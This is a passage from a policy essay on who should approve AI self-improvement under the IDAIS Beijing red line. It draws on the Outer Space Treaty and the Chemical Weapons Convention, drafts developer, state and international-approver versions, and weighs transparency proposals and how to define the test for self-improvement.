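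A red line can name the approver's role even if countries would choose different institutions to fill it. Britain might want a minister to approve self-improvement, while the United States might prefer an agency in its Commerce Department. Negotiators can allow for both by requiring each state to designate an authority, so this difference is not really a reason to leave the approver out.

The remaining argument is that negotiators can name an approver later, but the later IDAIS statements did not return to the question of who approves self-improvement. The Beijing signatories did intend to do more. They promised that future dialogues would build on their list of red lines, and called for methods of applying the red lines before there is a meaningful risk that an AI system will cross them.

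Clymer and colleagues addressed the missing criteria at a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They recommended that developers understand how they train and test their systems, detect agents that misuse computing power, tell their home governments about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. None of these recommendations gives anyone the power to approve or refuse AI self-improvement.

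Gaps can last even when a legislature has told an agency to fill them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) cites a 2022 American law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count.

A gap is most likely to be temporary if somebody has to fill it by a set date and the activity cannot go ahead until they do. AI developers benefit from this gap and can carry on as before, so it is likely to become permanent. The longer managers approve their agents' work, the more natural it becomes to read "human approval" as a manager's approval. By the time negotiators address the question, companies will have built their procedures around that reading and will say that changing them is expensive.

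Drafters could reverse this with a default rule that nobody in a country can give valid approval until its government has designated an approver. Developers would then press the government to designate one.

### How two treaties assign authorization

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came out of a sharper disagreement than the one over AI. According to The Space Review, one side in the Cold War wanted to encourage private companies in space, and the other wanted to ban them. The compromise, in Article VI, allowed private activity but made a state responsible for it, requiring "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Naming an approver helped bring the two sides together in this case, which is evidence against the view that it drives signatories away.

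The treaty makes the "appropriate" state the approver but does not define which state that is, or how it should authorize anything. Almost fifty years later, American lawyers were still arguing about what Article VI required. Ground Based Space Matters' *By the Outer Space Treaty’s Own Terms* (2016), a post on a space law blog, argued that American companies could operate in space without authorization, because the treaty does not bind them until Congress passes a law to apply it. On this view the United States was still complying, since Article VI lets each country decide how to carry it out. But that same month the government's legal adviser, in the State Department's *The Next Fifty Years of the Outer Space Treaty* (2016), pointed to a recent law on space resources that recognizes the need for federal authorization and supervision.

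But a government cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the gap open. If a private company commits an internationally wrongful act in space, its state is responsible whatever national law says, according to the International Institute of Space Law. Article VII also makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launched the object or paid for the launch, or if the launch used its territory or facility. Governments therefore have a reason to supervise companies even if nobody forces them to. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call's example gives them a similar reason. An AI treaty could do so by holding each state responsible for self-improvement on its territory, whether or not the state had approved it.

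The Chemical Weapons Convention is much more precise. It bans chemical weapons but lets states make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin, for research, medicine and protection. Who must approve depends on the activity, as set out in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* and the main text published by the OPCW, which implements the convention.

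| Activity | Who must approve it | International involvement |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory makes less than 100 g a year for research or medicine | Nobody, under the convention | No declaration or inspection |
| A larger facility makes the chemicals for a permitted purpose | The state | 180 days' notice for a new facility, an agreement on inspection procedures before it opens, then regular inspections |
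| A state wants to use a former weapons plant for a peaceful purpose | The conference of all member states, by a two-thirds vote if there is no consensus | The conference sets conditions and inspectors monitor the plant |

Every member also has a National Authority, which the convention makes a point of contact with the OPCW and other states. The convention doesn't give it the job of approving facilities, but a government can.

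The state may be approving a facility it runs itself, which looks much like a company approving its own research. This is tolerable because no state may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals for permitted purposes, and inspectors check the quantities. The Beijing red line has no equivalent limit, so once a human has approved and assisted, a system may improve itself by any amount. Such a limit would also be harder to set for AI, because inspectors cannot measure an improvement as easily as they can weigh a chemical.

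### Three versions of the Beijing red line

The Beijing sentence could name a developer, a state or an international body as the approver. Each version below would still cover new systems of similar or greater ability, and would replace the undefined "assistance" with a requirement that a person release the computing power.

With a developer as approver, it might read:

> No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a named officer of its developer has approved the act in writing beforehand.

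The company would have to register the officer and record each approval and what the officer knew at the time. Auditors could use the record to test whether the officer had understood the plan. A country could introduce this requirement within months. It would rule out approval by a junior engineer or by a thief who had stolen the model, and investigators would know whom to question after an accident. But the officer would still work for a company that wanted the plan approved.

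With a state as approver:

> No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless the state where the computers are has approved the act beforehand, through an authority it has designated for this purpose.

The authority would need legal power to refuse applications and enough experts to judge them. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. If half of them reviewed applications and five companies each sent in ten a day, each application would get almost two days of one person's time. If the companies sent in every experiment, and there were 5,000 a day in total, each would get about nine minutes. The authority would therefore need an exemption for small experiments, like the one for laboratories that make less than 100 g of a chemical. As with compute thresholds, developers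 could then make a lot of progress below the limit.

This version also has to specify which state's approval is needed. If a company in London rented computers in Texas, only the American authority would have to approve. Drafters could follow Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and involve both countries, but approval would take longer.

With an international body as approver:

> No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless an international agency has approved the act beforehand, at the request of the state where the computers are.

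The agency would have to see plans that companies regard as their most valuable secrets, and each government would worry about what the agency's experts from rival countries might learn. The agency would also need a way to enforce a refusal. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes one method, in which chips could carry out a licensed amount of computation and then stop until a "governor" gave new permission. The agency could block a project by withholding permission, without sending anyone to the data centre. Many governments would be reluctant to give a foreign body that much control over their computers.

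The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves international approval for exceptional cases, and this seems the most workable arrangement for AI too. States could approve most self-improvement under fixed limits, with an international agency inspecting the records. The agency would have to approve only the most dangerous projects, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without a person choosing the experiments. Governments would still have to agree on which projects those were.

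### Transparency before approval

Some people would rather not choose an approver yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. IFP examined the request and proposed 23 preparatory measures, none of which requires a developer to get permission. IFP does not think the automation of AI research justifies restrictions yet. It wants companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year, and the government to develop technology for verifying international agreements. CAISI would also draw up guidelines in advance on unacceptable risks and the human oversight that automated research needs.

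One of IFP's reasons is that better information and more expert officials would be useful even if self-improvement turned out to be slow or harmless, whereas a licensing system could then delay new medicines and other benefits without preventing any harm. IFP also warns against creating a regulator that someone could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. An approver that knew too little would probably either refuse everything or rely on what the developers told it.

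Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said they preferred reporting and monitoring to red lines, often without being asked. One argued that a limit set too early could block beneficial work, while a limit set too late would be useless when people needed it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require the largest developers to report to the government on how much of their research AI does, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. They would also report whether human oversight was meaningful, which depends partly on whether people can step in before the company uses an AI's work and whether the work arrives slowly enough for them to check it. The plan goes beyond disclosure by letting senior officials halt development in an emergency, but the order would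 lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

As an overseer under ARI's plan, the government could act quickly because it would already know what was going on. With transparency alone, a developer can disclose a dangerous project and carry on with it. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, under which CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If the model then caused a catastrophe, a court could not undo it by awarding damages.

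Transparency is a good first step if it leads to a decision. A law could require disclosure now, name the future approver, and state what finding would trigger the approval requirement. The approver could build up its staff in the meantime, and developers would know whose approval they would eventually need.

### Who writes the test

A red line that names an approver can still leave it unclear when a developer has to ask for approval. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement, and one researcher in Field and colleagues' study observed that a broad definition could cover software that optimises ordinary computer code. Another thought the difficulty was inherent, because the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people are worried about.

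Clymer and colleagues suggest two thresholds that show how much depends on the choice. A company reaches one when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. It reaches the other when agents could develop catastrophic abilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. A company that depended on its agents but was improving its models no faster than before would have crossed only the lower threshold. Under one test it would need approval, and under the other it could continue on its own authority, even if the same official was the approver in both cases. (Clymer and colleagues offer the thresholds as aids to discussion, not as triggers for action.)

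Whoever writes the test therefore shares the approver's power. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI and the developers jointly develop measures of self-improvement, using figures the developers supply. Khan objects that this would let the industry shape what counts as dangerous even if the government formally wrote the standard. She accepts that officials need the companies' expertise, but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say. ARI makes the same distinction between letting developers give input and letting them write the standard.

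Aguirre would avoid some of the problem by separating what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. Prohibitions need definitions that are as precise as possible, so he proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the computation behind any AI output. This limit leaves less room for argument over the test, though it measures self-improvement only indirectly.

Another option is to ask who made the decisions instead of how much the AI improved. An inspector could check whether a person chose the experiments and approved the training run, and would not have to measure the model's abilities. Companies could make their records misleading, but the approver would not have to wait for scientists to agree on a benchmark. That agreement could take a long time, as Conitzer argues that there are not yet even clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improvement is likely to turn out.

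The approver could also write the test, but it might then widen its own powers, or narrow them if a government wanted it to refuse fewer applications. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantities in its text, so an official who approves a facility cannot change them.
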